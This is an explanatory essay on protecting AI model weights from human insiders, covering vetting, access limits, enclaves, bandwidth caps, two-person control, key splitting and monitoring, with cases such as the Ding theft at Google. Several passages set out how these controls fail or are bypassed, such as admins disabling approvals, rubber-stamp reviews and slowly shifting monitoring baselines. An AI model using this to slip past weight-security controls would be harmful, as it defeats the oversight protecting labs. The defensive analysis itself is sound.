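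The North Korean schemes are discouraging evidence about deterring people who have a government behind them. Long prison sentences for American helpers haven't ended the schemes, though there may have been even more helpers without the prosecutions. Eight of the defendants indicted with the Wangs were still at large in April. But the teams do respond to the risk of discovery. According to the FBI, they now spread laptops across more homes, with fewer in each, and hire more helpers to avoid improved detection. Stricter checks have at least made the fraud more expensive, although they have also moved some of it elsewhere.

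Even if deterrence works, adding its effect to that of screening can count the same people twice. Suppose ten future insiders are considering a job, and three have a hidden tie that the lab would find. Without deterrence, all ten apply and the lab rejects three. If two of those three stay away because they expect to get caught, the lab rejects only one. Either way, three of the ten never get access. Deterrence reduces risk further only when it keeps away people whom the lab would have missed, or discourages misconduct after hiring.

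Rechecks after hiring can also deter employees, and this may be the most valuable form of deterrence, since most known spies decided to spy after they were hired. The evidence is thin here too, and fear of a recheck can push an employee toward spying, as it did with the indebted engineer Thomas Cavanagh. A lab can reduce that danger by offering help to staff who disclose money trouble or foreign pressure early.

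### The harm done by trusting vetting too much

Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the insider problem. They argue that checks often miss signs of trouble and that even a completely trustworthy employee can be coerced. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

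They also describe a "halo effect", in which managers assume that well-liked employees must be trustworthy. In 1984, after Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials strengthened her protection against outsiders. Some suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused on political grounds. Two of those bodyguards, one of them a longtime favorite, then killed her. Her reason for refusing was serious, and most Sikh guards were no danger to her. A rule for all guards near her might have lowered the risk without singling anyone out.

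The FBI's treatment of Hanssen is closer to what could happen at an AI lab. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that the bureau had trusted employees to stay loyal throughout their careers. It had not adopted precautions that other intelligence agencies used, such as regular counterintelligence polygraphs, financial disclosure and proper audits of computer use. Hanssen could search the FBI's database for his name to learn whether he was under investigation. His original background investigation may have been sound, but the bureau treated it as a substitute for checking what he did afterwards.

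These precautions should apply to the people who run security as much as to anyone else. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong reviews for staff who know an organization's security measures in detail. Nathan Laatsch, who had worked on insider threats at the Defense Intelligence Agency, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to transmitting national defense information (McClallen 2026, *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage*).

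Overconfidence in vetting can leave a lab worse off than if it had never vetted anyone. Suppose vetting lowers insider risk by 20% and a second control halves the remaining risk. The lab would face 40% of its original risk with both controls, or 50% with only the second. If managers believe vetting stops nearly everyone and drop the second control, the risk rises to 80%.

Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because security failed, so their guide can't show how often background checks succeed or how often managers relax other controls because of them. They also call screening important. Their argument justifies keeping other safeguards however good the vetting looks, but not assuming that vetting has no effect.

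### What a plan may claim, and how to test it

A lab can measure part of what its vetting catches by sending fabricated applications through its normal hiring process. With legal advice and the consent of everyone whose details it uses, it could have one person apply and another appear on video, or submit a résumé with an invented job. The screeners and staffing agencies shouldn't know which applications are tests. The lab should also include ordinary applicants with nothing to hide, because a screener who rejects everyone would catch every fake.

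Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If screeners stop 18 of 20 fakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Tests also have to be independent. Bunn and Sagan report that managers of the guard company at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings mock attackers would target. The company received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

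A plan can reasonably make these claims:

- For false identities and invented histories, it may claim the share of fakes that its screeners stop, multiplied by the share of insider risk that such people pose. The claim should cover contractors only if the tests did. The lab should also try sending a different person to work after the identity check.
- For undisclosed foreign ties, it may claim only the ties that its investigators could find. Volunteers with a publicly recorded foreign post can leave it off their forms, and the lab can count how many omissions its investigators notice.
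- For recent serious offenses, it may claim to find them reliably if screeners identify volunteers with known records in several places. It needs separate evidence that rejecting such people lowers the risk to the weights.
- For people deterred from applying, its main estimate should claim nothing. The lab could randomly vary whether job advertisements mention an in-person identity check, then compare how many fraudulent applications each version attracts. That would measure deterrence of crude fraud, but not of a patient intelligence service.
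- For staff deterred after hiring, the main estimate should also claim nothing. An anonymous survey can ask how likely employees think the lab would be to discover an undisclosed foreign payment. A higher answer after the lab introduces random rechecks would show that the first step of the mechanism works, though not that anyone had decided against stealing.

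## Limiting who can reach the weights and requiring two people to act

If a background investigation stops about a fifth of future insiders, the lab still hires the rest, and the harm they can do depends on the access it gives them. A lab can reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, limit what each of them can do with the weights, and require a second person for the most dangerous actions. These measures work even when nobody knows who the insiders are.

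### Fewer people with access

The expected number of harmful insiders who can reach the weights is the number of people with access multiplied by the base rate. Suppose 0.5% of people with access would become harmful in a given year, an illustrative figure far higher than the known rate of espionage among Americans with clearances. A lab where 1,000 people can reach the weights should then expect five harmful insiders a year. If it limits access to 20 people, it should expect 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The chance of having at least one in a given year falls from over 99% to about 9.5%.

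Vetting alone would have to lower the risk per person by 98% to match that. Vetting that catches 20% of insiders and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else leaves about 4.4 expected insiders instead of five.

The 98% figure still overstates the benefit of access minimization, because it assumes that the 20 people who keep access are no more likely to turn than the original 1,000. A foreign intelligence service that learns their names can concentrate on them. If that raises their base rate fivefold, to 2.5%, the lab should expect 0.5 insiders a year, still a tenth of the original number. The 980 people who lost access still work at the lab, and one of them might steal a custodian's credentials or tamper with software that custodians use.

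A smaller group also makes good vetting affordable. A budget of $1 million pays for $1,000 of checks on each of 1,000 people, or $50,000 on each of 20. If the deeper checks catch more insiders, the plan should credit the extra risk reduction to vetting.

The count has to include everyone who could obtain the weights without anyone else's agreement. Besides researchers, that may mean technicians, people who manage accounts and encryption keys, engineers who can change the software that handles the weights, and anyone who can direct an AI agent with access. RAND suggests a separate SL3 limit for each kind of access: 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. A plan that reports only the 20 who can make copies leaves out most of the people a reviewer should ask about.

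### Enclaves, approved code and slow connections

The strictest designs keep the weights and the machines that run them in an enclave, an isolated part of the lab's network. Thiergart and colleagues propose allowing only approved software to run there. Staff would test and cryptographically sign each program before it entered, and nobody could write and run code interactively inside. An engineer who wanted to fine-tune the model would submit a program for approval instead of logging in and typing commands.

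Approving code safely is hard because code that looks harmless can still leak the weights. RAND points out that if a function returns a single weight, someone could call it repeatedly until they had the whole file. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips cannot stop a person from combining individually approved operations to extract data. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a program could do if someone ran it a billion times.

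A cap on outgoing data limits the damage when reviewers miss something. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. But RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because a compressed copy can perform well and part of a model might already be dangerous.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 100 gigabytes |
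|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of a 1-terabyte file per year (about 13 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example of a limit for SL4. Even a connection of 1 megabit per second is about 80 times faster than that limit.

The lab should build the bandwidth cap into hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry more, so that no administrator can raise it in software. The cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, and enclaves need drives. Thiergart and colleagues require staff to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the capped connection. The people who handle those drives need closer supervision than the people who only use the network.

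The cap also depends on the enclave's legitimate output being much smaller than the weights. Thirteen kilobits per second is about 260 words of plain text a second, which might be enough for a research team that reads summaries of its experiments. A chatbot with millions of users produces far more, so the copies that serve customers need other controls. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. A reviewer should ask which copies of the model a plan's cap covers before giving it any credit.

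Limits on individual researchers are weaker when several cooperate. RAND suggests that a lab could give each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and allow perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte and about eight years for 100 gigabytes. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 100 gigabytes in two months.

### A cleared technician who could read everything

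Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top secret clearance and an account on a classified network that he helped maintain. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes how he used the account to read intelligence reports unrelated to his work. He posted some of them on Discord, a chat platform. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

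Adjudicators approved his clearance in June 2021, and the FBI believes he may have started posting classified information by February 2022. The adjudicators had weighed some negative information from his background check, and a stricter adjudicator might have stopped him, but nobody passed that information on to his unit.

Teixeira's unit could have prevented much of the leak without improving his vetting. The inspector general concluded that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it, but don't need the intelligence stored on it. Some personnel thought anyone with a clearance and an account was allowed to read anything on the network. The unit encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they understood why their work mattered. On night shifts Teixeira could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what he printed. Supervisors ordered him at least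 twice to stop looking up intelligence, but he still had access when a colleague caught him doing it again in January 2023.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people after the Discord leaks. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023), it called clearance levels and need to know "two fundamentally distinct concepts". An AI lab confuses the two if it lets everyone who passes its top level of vetting read the weights.

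A technician who replaces failed drives at a lab needs physical access to the machines but not readable weights. If the weights are encrypted and only the AI chips can decrypt them, a stolen drive is useless without the key. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that do this without relying on the rest of the computer to be secure, but say commercial chips still fall short. Until better chips are available, a lab should count some of its technicians among the people who can reach the weights.

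### Two people and a split key

Some people still have to be able to copy the weights, change the software around them or carry a drive between buildings. Two-person control stops any of them from doing so alone. In software, one of them requests an action and the system waits until another approves it. In a server room, two authorized people have to be present.

A lab can also split the key that decrypts the weights among several custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. The lab treats the key as a number and draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number. Each custodian gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, so any two custodians can recover the key. A custodian with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height.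 Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, but the idea is the same. If the lab uses a parabola instead of a line, recovering the key takes three custodians.

Splitting a key protects it only until the custodians combine the shares. If they do that on an ordinary computer, whoever controls the computer can copy the key and use it alone from then on. The lab should combine the shares inside protected hardware that can use the key without revealing it.

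RAND recommends stricter rules for more dangerous actions. At SL3, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve every authorized copy of the full weights. At SL4, a change to the software around the weights cannot receive final approval until at least 24 hours after it is proposed. The wait gives other staff time to notice and object if an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers tries to propose and approve a change overnight. RAND also recommends guards and locks at SL4 that stop even two people together from reaching the machines without further approval.

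### The chance that two insiders work together

With 20 custodians and a base rate of 0.5% a year, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 9.5%. One corrupt custodian could steal the weights if no second approver were required, but under two-person control a theft needs two. The 20 custodians form 190 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are corrupt is 0.5% × 0.5%, or one in 40,000. The chance that at least one such pair exists is about 0.45%, so the two-person rule lowers the risk by about 95%.

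The 95% figure depends on custodians becoming corrupt independently, which is unlikely. A corrupt custodian who needs a partner will look for one, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian may approach that person's friends. Let q be the chance that a lone corrupt custodian gains a willing partner during the year. There is about a 9.1% chance that exactly one custodian is corrupt, so recruitment adds 9.1% × q to the 0.45%.

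| Chance of gaining a partner (q) | Yearly chance of a corrupt pair | Fall from 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% | 95% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 86% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 71% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 48% |

Even a 10% chance of finding a partner triples the risk that remains.

A recruiter's chance of success depends heavily on whether honest colleagues report the approach. Suppose 2% of custodians would agree to help. If half of all custodians would report the recruiter, someone who asks colleagues one at a time has about a 4% chance of finding a partner before being reported. If only 5% would report it, the chance is about 21%. Colleagues may not report everything they know. Some of Teixeira's held back details of his behavior because they feared that security officials might "overreact".

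The number of custodians matters more under a two-person rule than without one, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Going from 20 custodians to 50 raises the chance of a corrupt pair from 0.45% to 2.6%, even if nobody recruits anyone. A lab may have trouble keeping the number low. Keeping two custodians at a site around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, which is more than eight full-time people, not counting vacation cover. A lab with five such sites would need more than 40.

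Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. If the system picks the approver at random, a corrupt custodian with one partner among 19 colleagues has about a 5% chance of getting that partner on each request. The system has to lock the content of the request before it picks the approver. Otherwise the custodian can submit harmless requests until the partner is picked, and then change the request.

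### How often people collude

The largest recent set of cases comes from fraud at ordinary workplaces. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated around the world. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases (two in 18%, three or more in 31%). The share involving two or more people was 54% in technology companies and 33% in the United States and Canada.

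Those numbers overstate the problem for a lab that requires two custodians. Fellow employees made up 48% of the accomplices, and most of the others were vendors or customers. A vendor can help an employee submit a false invoice but can't approve copying the weights. If the 48% applies to cases as well as to accomplices, about 24% of the frauds involved at least two employees. In Carnegie Mellon University's data on malicious insiders, about 12% had colluded with another insider.

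If a planner uses 12% and 24% as values for q, the two-person rule lowers the risk by 84% and 72%. These figures are rough because the share of known offenders who had a partner is different from the chance of finding one. Many people who committed fraud alone didn't need help, and might have looked for it if their employer had required a second approval. But asking a colleague to help a foreign government steal weights is more dangerous than asking for help with padded expenses. The fraud data still make it hard to defend a plan that only multiplies two small probabilities together.

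The median loss also rose with the number of perpetrators, from $55,000 with one to $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups can get around controls that would stop one person, though a bigger opportunity may also attract more people. For the most dangerous actions, such as making a full copy of the weights, a lab has good reason to require approval from a third person who works on a different team and has a different manager.

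### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had a top secret clearance and a system administrator's access. According to an August 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, an agency contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency began a program of 40 security measures in June 2013. It planned to require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms, and to have fewer users with special privileges and fewer "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move data on removable drives.

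In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The auditors examined seven of the measures they considered most important and visited four sites. They judged two measures complete and two partly complete, including two-person access. The other three, which included both reductions in the number of people with special access, had not been effective. At three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked server racks, so a person who entered one of those rooms legitimately could have reached the equipment without a key.

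AI labs can learn from the agency's attempt to cut the number of privileged users. According to Motherboard, it removed privileges "arbitrarily" from some users and had them reapply over the next three months, and it couldn't tell the auditors how many privileged users it had before or after the cut. People whose work still required the access had good reason to ask for it back. A lab would do better to change the work first, so that fewer people need the access, and to count privileged users from the start.

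The two-person rule took the NSA even longer. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency's inspector general had found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. Burgess (2022) reported the same shortcoming in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, more than eight years after Snowden's leak. The NSA fell short despite having money, expertise and pressure from Congress, so a young company shouldn't expect to introduce such a rule in a few months.

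These audits measured whether the NSA had put its controls in place, not how many thefts the controls prevented. They are evidence that a documented control may not be in place, but they don't show that two-person control fails when an organization enforces it. Even a summary can mislead, as when Government Executive (2017) listed two-person access among four steps the agency had implemented, although the auditors had called it only partly implemented. A reviewer who reads that a lab has "implemented" two-person control should ask which sites and actions it covers and who has checked.

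### Nuclear weapons

The US military has required two people around nuclear weapons for decades. Each must be able to recognize when the other does something wrong, so a guard who doesn't understand the equipment can't serve as the second person for a technician. In a Minuteman missile launch center, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

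The military combines the two-person rule with continuing checks on the people it covers, through its Personnel Reliability Program. RAND recommends a similar program at SL4 for staff with direct access to weights. No American nuclear weapon is known to have been stolen, but because the military also uses these checks, armed guards and locks, that record can't show how much the second person contributes.

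There is also evidence that when one person in a working pair misbehaves, the other is more likely to do so too. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about the cheating and not reporting it. All of them had passed the reliability checks, and the misconduct had spread through a shared workplace culture, though cheating on a test is very different from stealing a warhead.

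Nuclear practice is a better guide to handling physical media than to reviewing code. A second person can easily see a colleague put a drive in a bag. It is much harder to see that one line in a long program will slowly leak weights, and an approver who can't read the program adds almost no protection.

### How two-person rules break down

A custodian who receives dozens of routine requests a day, almost all of them legitimate, gets used to approving them and soon feels that reading each one carefully is a waste of time. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, after people at several stages had skipped required checks.

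If approvers examine only one request in three, a lone corrupt custodian who makes a single bad request gets it through about two-thirds of the time. Requiring a second person's approval then lowers the yearly risk from lone custodians from 9.5% to about 6.4%, a reduction of only a third. A lab can measure how often approvers examine requests by having its security team submit harmless test requests that a careful approver should reject. It can raise that rate by automating routine work so that custodians see fewer requests, and by making sure that each approver understands the task.

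When a service used by millions of people fails, an engineer may want to bypass the second approval and explain later. The standards institute advises organizations to consider this problem where immediate action is necessary for public or environmental safety. For model weights, the lab can avoid most of this problem by allowing one person to shut a system down in an emergency, but never to copy the weights or loosen the controls around them. RAND goes further at SL5 and puts security ahead of keeping the service running. That means a longer outage when no second custodian is available, and a lab that isn't willing to accept the outage should say so in its plan.

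Senior people can create exceptions even when there is no emergency. ACFE found that a lack of internal controls, or someone overriding them, contributed to more than half of frauds. The median loss was $475,000 when the perpetrator was an owner or executive, compared with $50,000 for other employees. A custodian should be able to refuse a rushed request from the chief executive without risking their job.

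The approval system's administrators may be the most serious weakness. If one of them can add an approver, take over an approver's account or turn the two-person requirement off, that person can act alone. Suppose 20 custodians work under a two-person rule and five administrators can each bypass it. The chance that at least one administrator is corrupt is about 2.5% a year, more than five times the 0.45% chance that at least two custodians are independently corrupt. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the requirement through special features of the software or by reaching the files another way. Changes to the approval system should therefore also need two people, with records that those people can't edit.

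### Researchers and evaluators who need access

The main objection to small access lists is that AI researchers need freedom to experiment. An interpretability researcher, who studies a model's inner workings, may want to inspect any part of the model, alter something, and look again a minute later. RAND acknowledges that popular software for interpretability research and debugging gives its users full access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts access to the low tens of people. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

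The lab can avoid much of this conflict by letting researchers use the weights without being able to read them. RAND describes an interface for fine-tuning in which researchers send data into the model, receive its outputs and send back the corrections that training requires, without opening the weight file. Researchers who need to run their own code could do so on a server with a strict output limit. For the few projects that need complete freedom, the lab could provide a room with no outside connections and keep electronic devices out of it. The scheme from Thiergart and colleagues would still let researchers prototype quickly outside the enclave with lower-risk models.

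That reply is persuasive for routine training and testing, but weaker for exploratory work on the most capable models. If each new program needs a day of review before it enters the enclave, a problem that takes ten attempts to solve will take at least ten days instead of an afternoon. Some of the delayed work will be safety research. A lab may reasonably decide that the delay outweighs the security benefit for some models, but it should then count every researcher with broad access when it estimates insider risk, and accept the higher estimate. A lab that gives 300 people access through exceptions can't claim the risk reduction of a 20-person access list.

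Outside evaluators should be counted among the people who can reach the weights if they receive access like an employee's. If a lab with 20 custodians gives five evaluators the same access to the weights, and the evaluators are as likely to be corrupt as the custodians, the chance of at least one corrupt person rises from 9.5% to 11.8%. Another organization may have hired and vetted the evaluators, so the lab needs to know what that vetting involved. RAND's SL3 rules bar third-party services from the weights, and its SL4 rules bar third parties altogether. However, most evaluations require questioning a model or running tests on it, which evaluators can do through a controlled interface. An evaluator can have an office, a badge and access to internal documents without being able to copy the weights, and a plan should state which of these evaluators will have.

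## Monitoring staff who have access

Even a lab with a short access list and a two-person rule has to trust some people with the weights, and any of them may become a risk after their last background check. Monitoring can catch an insider whose record is still clean, but it protects the weights only if someone notices the misuse and stops it before the copying is finished.

### What a lab can watch

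Access logs record who opened a file or ran a program, and when. A reviewer might find that a custodian requested the weights for a project that ended months ago. Other tools record data movement, such as transfers to a removable drive, a printer or an address outside the network.

Google used several of these methods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Leon Ding, the engineer who stole its AI trade secrets. The company logged certain transfers to and from its network. It also kept badge times and login locations in one database, where software and human analysts looked for signs of misuse. If an employee seemed to enter an office while logging in from somewhere else, the security team should have received an alert.

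AI systems can also build a baseline of each person's usual logins, file access and communications, then flag departures from it, as INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) describes. An engineer who changes teams will depart from the baseline too, so an alert is only a reason to look more closely. INSA also warns that a sophisticated insider may disguise their activity, for example by changing habits so slowly that the baseline shifts with them.

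Colleagues notice things that no log contains, such as a new bitterness toward the company or a strange request to borrow a password. Labs also have good reason to monitor staff more closely when they resign or are about to lose their jobs.

A lab can monitor some staff more closely than others. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, proposes only periodic checks on staff with basic access, but close monitoring of how those with the most sensitive access use the protected systems.

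### From an alert to suspended access

An analyst who receives an alert first looks for an innocent explanation, such as an approved transfer or a new assignment. If there isn't one, the lab suspends the person's access, preserves the logs, searches them for earlier incidents and interviews the person. It then restores or permanently revokes access and decides whether to call the police. Software can suspend access automatically, but INSA cautions that acting on a false alarm without human review can create legal and reputational risks.

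When monitoring flags an employee, the lab should usually suspend their access to the weights before investigating. Losing access for an afternoon does an employee very little harm, as long as managers don't treat the suspension as an accusation, whereas a mistake in vetting can deprive an applicant of a job. A lab can therefore accept a higher false-positive rate from monitoring than from vetting.

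How quickly monitoring must stop a theft depends on the limit on outgoing data. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief can take 100 gigabytes in about 13 minutes, so an analyst who reads the alert the next morning is too late. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes nine days, and an analyst who responds within a day stops it after at most about 11% of the data has left. A plan that credits monitoring with preventing theft should state how long the theft would take and how long an analyst would take to respond.

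### What the Secret Service and CERT found

The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, a computer security research group, studied 150 insider crimes in American critical infrastructure (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008). *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), the part of that project on sabotage, examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider set out to damage an organization or harm a particular person. The researchers worked backward from the damage, using court records, investigators' files and interviews.

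Of these insiders, 30% had a previous arrest, but arrests are common among Americans in general. Brame and colleagues (2012), in *Cumulative Prevalence of Arrest From Ages 8 to 23 in a National Sample*, estimated that between a quarter and two-fifths of young Americans have been arrested by age 23. The saboteurs were also 96% male, and men are arrested more often than women. Rejecting every applicant with an arrest would therefore probably have lowered the risk per person very little.

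Warning signs that appeared on the job were far more common. Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of the insiders held a grievance beforehand, and in 92% of those cases it was about work. About 80% had behaved in ways that worried someone, nearly always someone at work. In 31% of cases, other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities. These findings favor monitoring over hiring checks, especially monitoring that makes it easy for colleagues to report concerns.

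However, the worrying behavior included lateness, arguments with coworkers and poor performance. A lab of 1,000 people probably has dozens of employees who fit that description and would never sabotage anything. The study had no comparison group of harmless staff, so the 80% is not a detection rate. The study also covered only incidents that reached the press, the courts or the Secret Service.

The clearest lesson is that labs should end a person's access the moment their job ends. At the time of the attack, 59% of the insiders had left the organization, and in 26% of cases they could still get in because the employer had never disabled their access. Ending access on departure doesn't require predicting anyone's behavior or noticing a warning sign, so a security plan should credit the benefit to access minimization.

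In another 31% of cases, the insider attacked even though the employer had disabled their access, sometimes by using a coworker's account or one they had secretly created. Labs therefore need to look for unfamiliar accounts and change shared passwords when an administrator leaves.

The sabotage study left out thefts of information, which differ in timing because a thief usually has to act while still employed. In *Insider Threat Control* (2011), Hanley and Montelibano of CERT reported that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They suggested reviewing a departing employee's recent transfers. Such reviews are sensible and inexpensive, but they may miss material the thief took long before.

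### Leon Ding at Google

The Ding case is the best-documented insider theft from a leading AI developer. The timeline below comes from the indictment and The Wire China's reporting on the trial.

| Date | Event | What Google could have known |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Ding starts at Google | A check could confirm a US master's degree and jobs at two American chip-design firms |
| August 2020 | Ding begins talking to a recruiter in China | Nothing from the hiring check, which was long over |
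| May–June 2022 | Ding starts taking confidential files, and a Beijing startup offers him its top technical job | Google logs the transfers but doesn't recognize them as theft; Ding doesn't disclose the offer |
| October 2022–March 2023 | Ding stays in China and meets investors for the startup | Google's rules tell staff to report remote work abroad |
| May 2023 | The main series of thefts ends, and Ding applies to a startup program with a company of his own | Ding doesn't disclose the company |
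| November 24, 2023 | Ding presents the company at an investor event in Beijing | The organizer publishes a summary the next day |
| December 2–8, 2023 | Ding takes more files; Google notices and interviews him | Ding denies having another job and signs a statement that he has deleted the files; the investigator closes the case |
| December 26, 2023 | Ding resigns | His one-way ticket to Beijing is for January 7 |
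| December 28–29, 2023 | Someone outside Google reports the Beijing presentation | Google suspends his access about an hour later, then finds the earlier thefts in its logs |

A hiring check could have found almost nothing, because the first known contact with the recruiter came 15 months after Ding started, and the first theft three years after. Google could have noted that Ding was a Chinese national, but so were many employees who stole nothing. Later searches of Chinese company registers wouldn't have prevented much either, because Ding incorporated his company in October 2023, five months after the main thefts ended.

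Monitoring had a much better chance of catching the theft but mostly missed it. Ding kept his access for 19 months after he first stole files. In December, his laptop connected from China while badge records placed him at his office in California, because he had asked an intern to scan his badge. Google had described an alert for this kind of mismatch but didn't flag this one. A harmless habit had made the badge records much less useful for security. The intern testified that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google began requiring people to come into the office.

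The interview on December 8 was the other missed opportunity. Google's monitoring had detected the new transfers within days, but the investigator accepted Ding's answers and didn't discover the earlier ones. Ding copied the stolen secrets to his own computer after the interview. He did so less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). If Google had suspended his access and searched a year and a half of logs on December 8, it might have been able to intervene before he copied them.

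Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat had been "horrific". That seems harsh, because Google moved fast after an outsider's tip exposed Ding, and its logs later became important evidence. But the tip was luck, and a plan shouldn't credit monitoring for it.

The case now looks less like state espionage than it did in January 2026, when a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage convictions because there wasn't enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven trade-secret theft convictions stand. On September 1, the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former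 Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If a disorganized thief went unnoticed for a year and a half at one of the world's richest technology companies, a lab shouldn't assume that its monitoring will catch an insider trained by a foreign intelligence service. The comparison is limited because Ding took documents, which are much smaller than a file of model weights and look much more like ordinary work. It is also a single, unusually visible case. Lyons testified that companies never report most economic espionage, so thefts that monitoring stops early may rarely become public, and undiscovered thefts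 don't either.

### Fraud losses with and without monitoring

Researchers have far more cases of fraud to study. ACFE's 2026 survey, the source of the earlier figures on collusion, compares victim organizations that had a particular control with those that didn't. The median loss was 53% lower at organizations that proactively monitored and analyzed their data, according to the accounting firm Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Management review was associated with a 55% lower median loss, and surprise audits and a formal code of conduct were each associated with a 50% lower one.

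Pre-hire background checks raised no red flag for some 88% of the checked fraudsters in the survey, and employers hired the other 12% despite a red flag, according to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026). In 4% of cases, the fraudster had a previous fraud conviction. By contrast, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioral warning sign, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026).

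These figures don't show that monitoring halves losses or that background checks achieve almost nothing. The 88% figure excludes would-be fraudsters whom background checks kept from being hired. The 84% figure comes from investigators who already knew who was guilty, and many honest employees also have money trouble or bad moods.

The 53% is a correlation, and ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" lower losses. Companies that monitor their data probably also have better managers and more auditors. The same problem is clearer in the 50% figure for codes of conduct, which must largely reflect the kind of company that writes one, since few people believe that a document alone halves fraud.

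Monitoring can also lower the median known loss without reducing actual losses. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer ten frauds, five of $200,000 and five of $20,000. The group without monitoring discovers only the large ones, so its median known loss is $200,000. The group with monitoring discovers all ten, so its median is $110,000, which is 45% lower even though both groups lost the same amount.

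Even if the 53% reduction is real, it wouldn't carry over to model weights. Many frauds go on for months, so a company that catches one halfway through may save half the money, but catching a thief after the weights have been copied doesn't prevent the loss.

### False alarms and simulated insiders

Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, according to trial testimony reported by The Wire China. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, analysts would receive 60 false alarms a day, or about 21,900 a year. If one thief made 40 transfers during that year and the detector flagged half of them, only about one alert in 1,100 would be genuine. A strict polygraph threshold has the same problem with rare events, since it flags many innocent people for each guilty one.

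If analysts are so used to false alarms that they recognize only one genuine alert in ten, each transfer has a 5% chance of exposing the thief. Over 40 transfers the chance rises to 87%, which is a strong argument for monitoring. But a thief who needs only one transfer still has just a 5% chance of being exposed. The 87% also assumes that the chance of detecting each transfer is independent, when a detector that can't recognize one transfer will probably miss the next for the same reason. Ding took more than 1,000 files in the main series of thefts without Google noticing.

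A short access list makes false alarms much easier to manage. If 20 custodians each carry out 50 operations on the weights a day, the lab has to monitor 1,000 events instead of six million. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 100 would produce ten false alarms a day, few enough for one person to examine properly. The lab can therefore make its detector far more sensitive around the weights than it could across the whole company.

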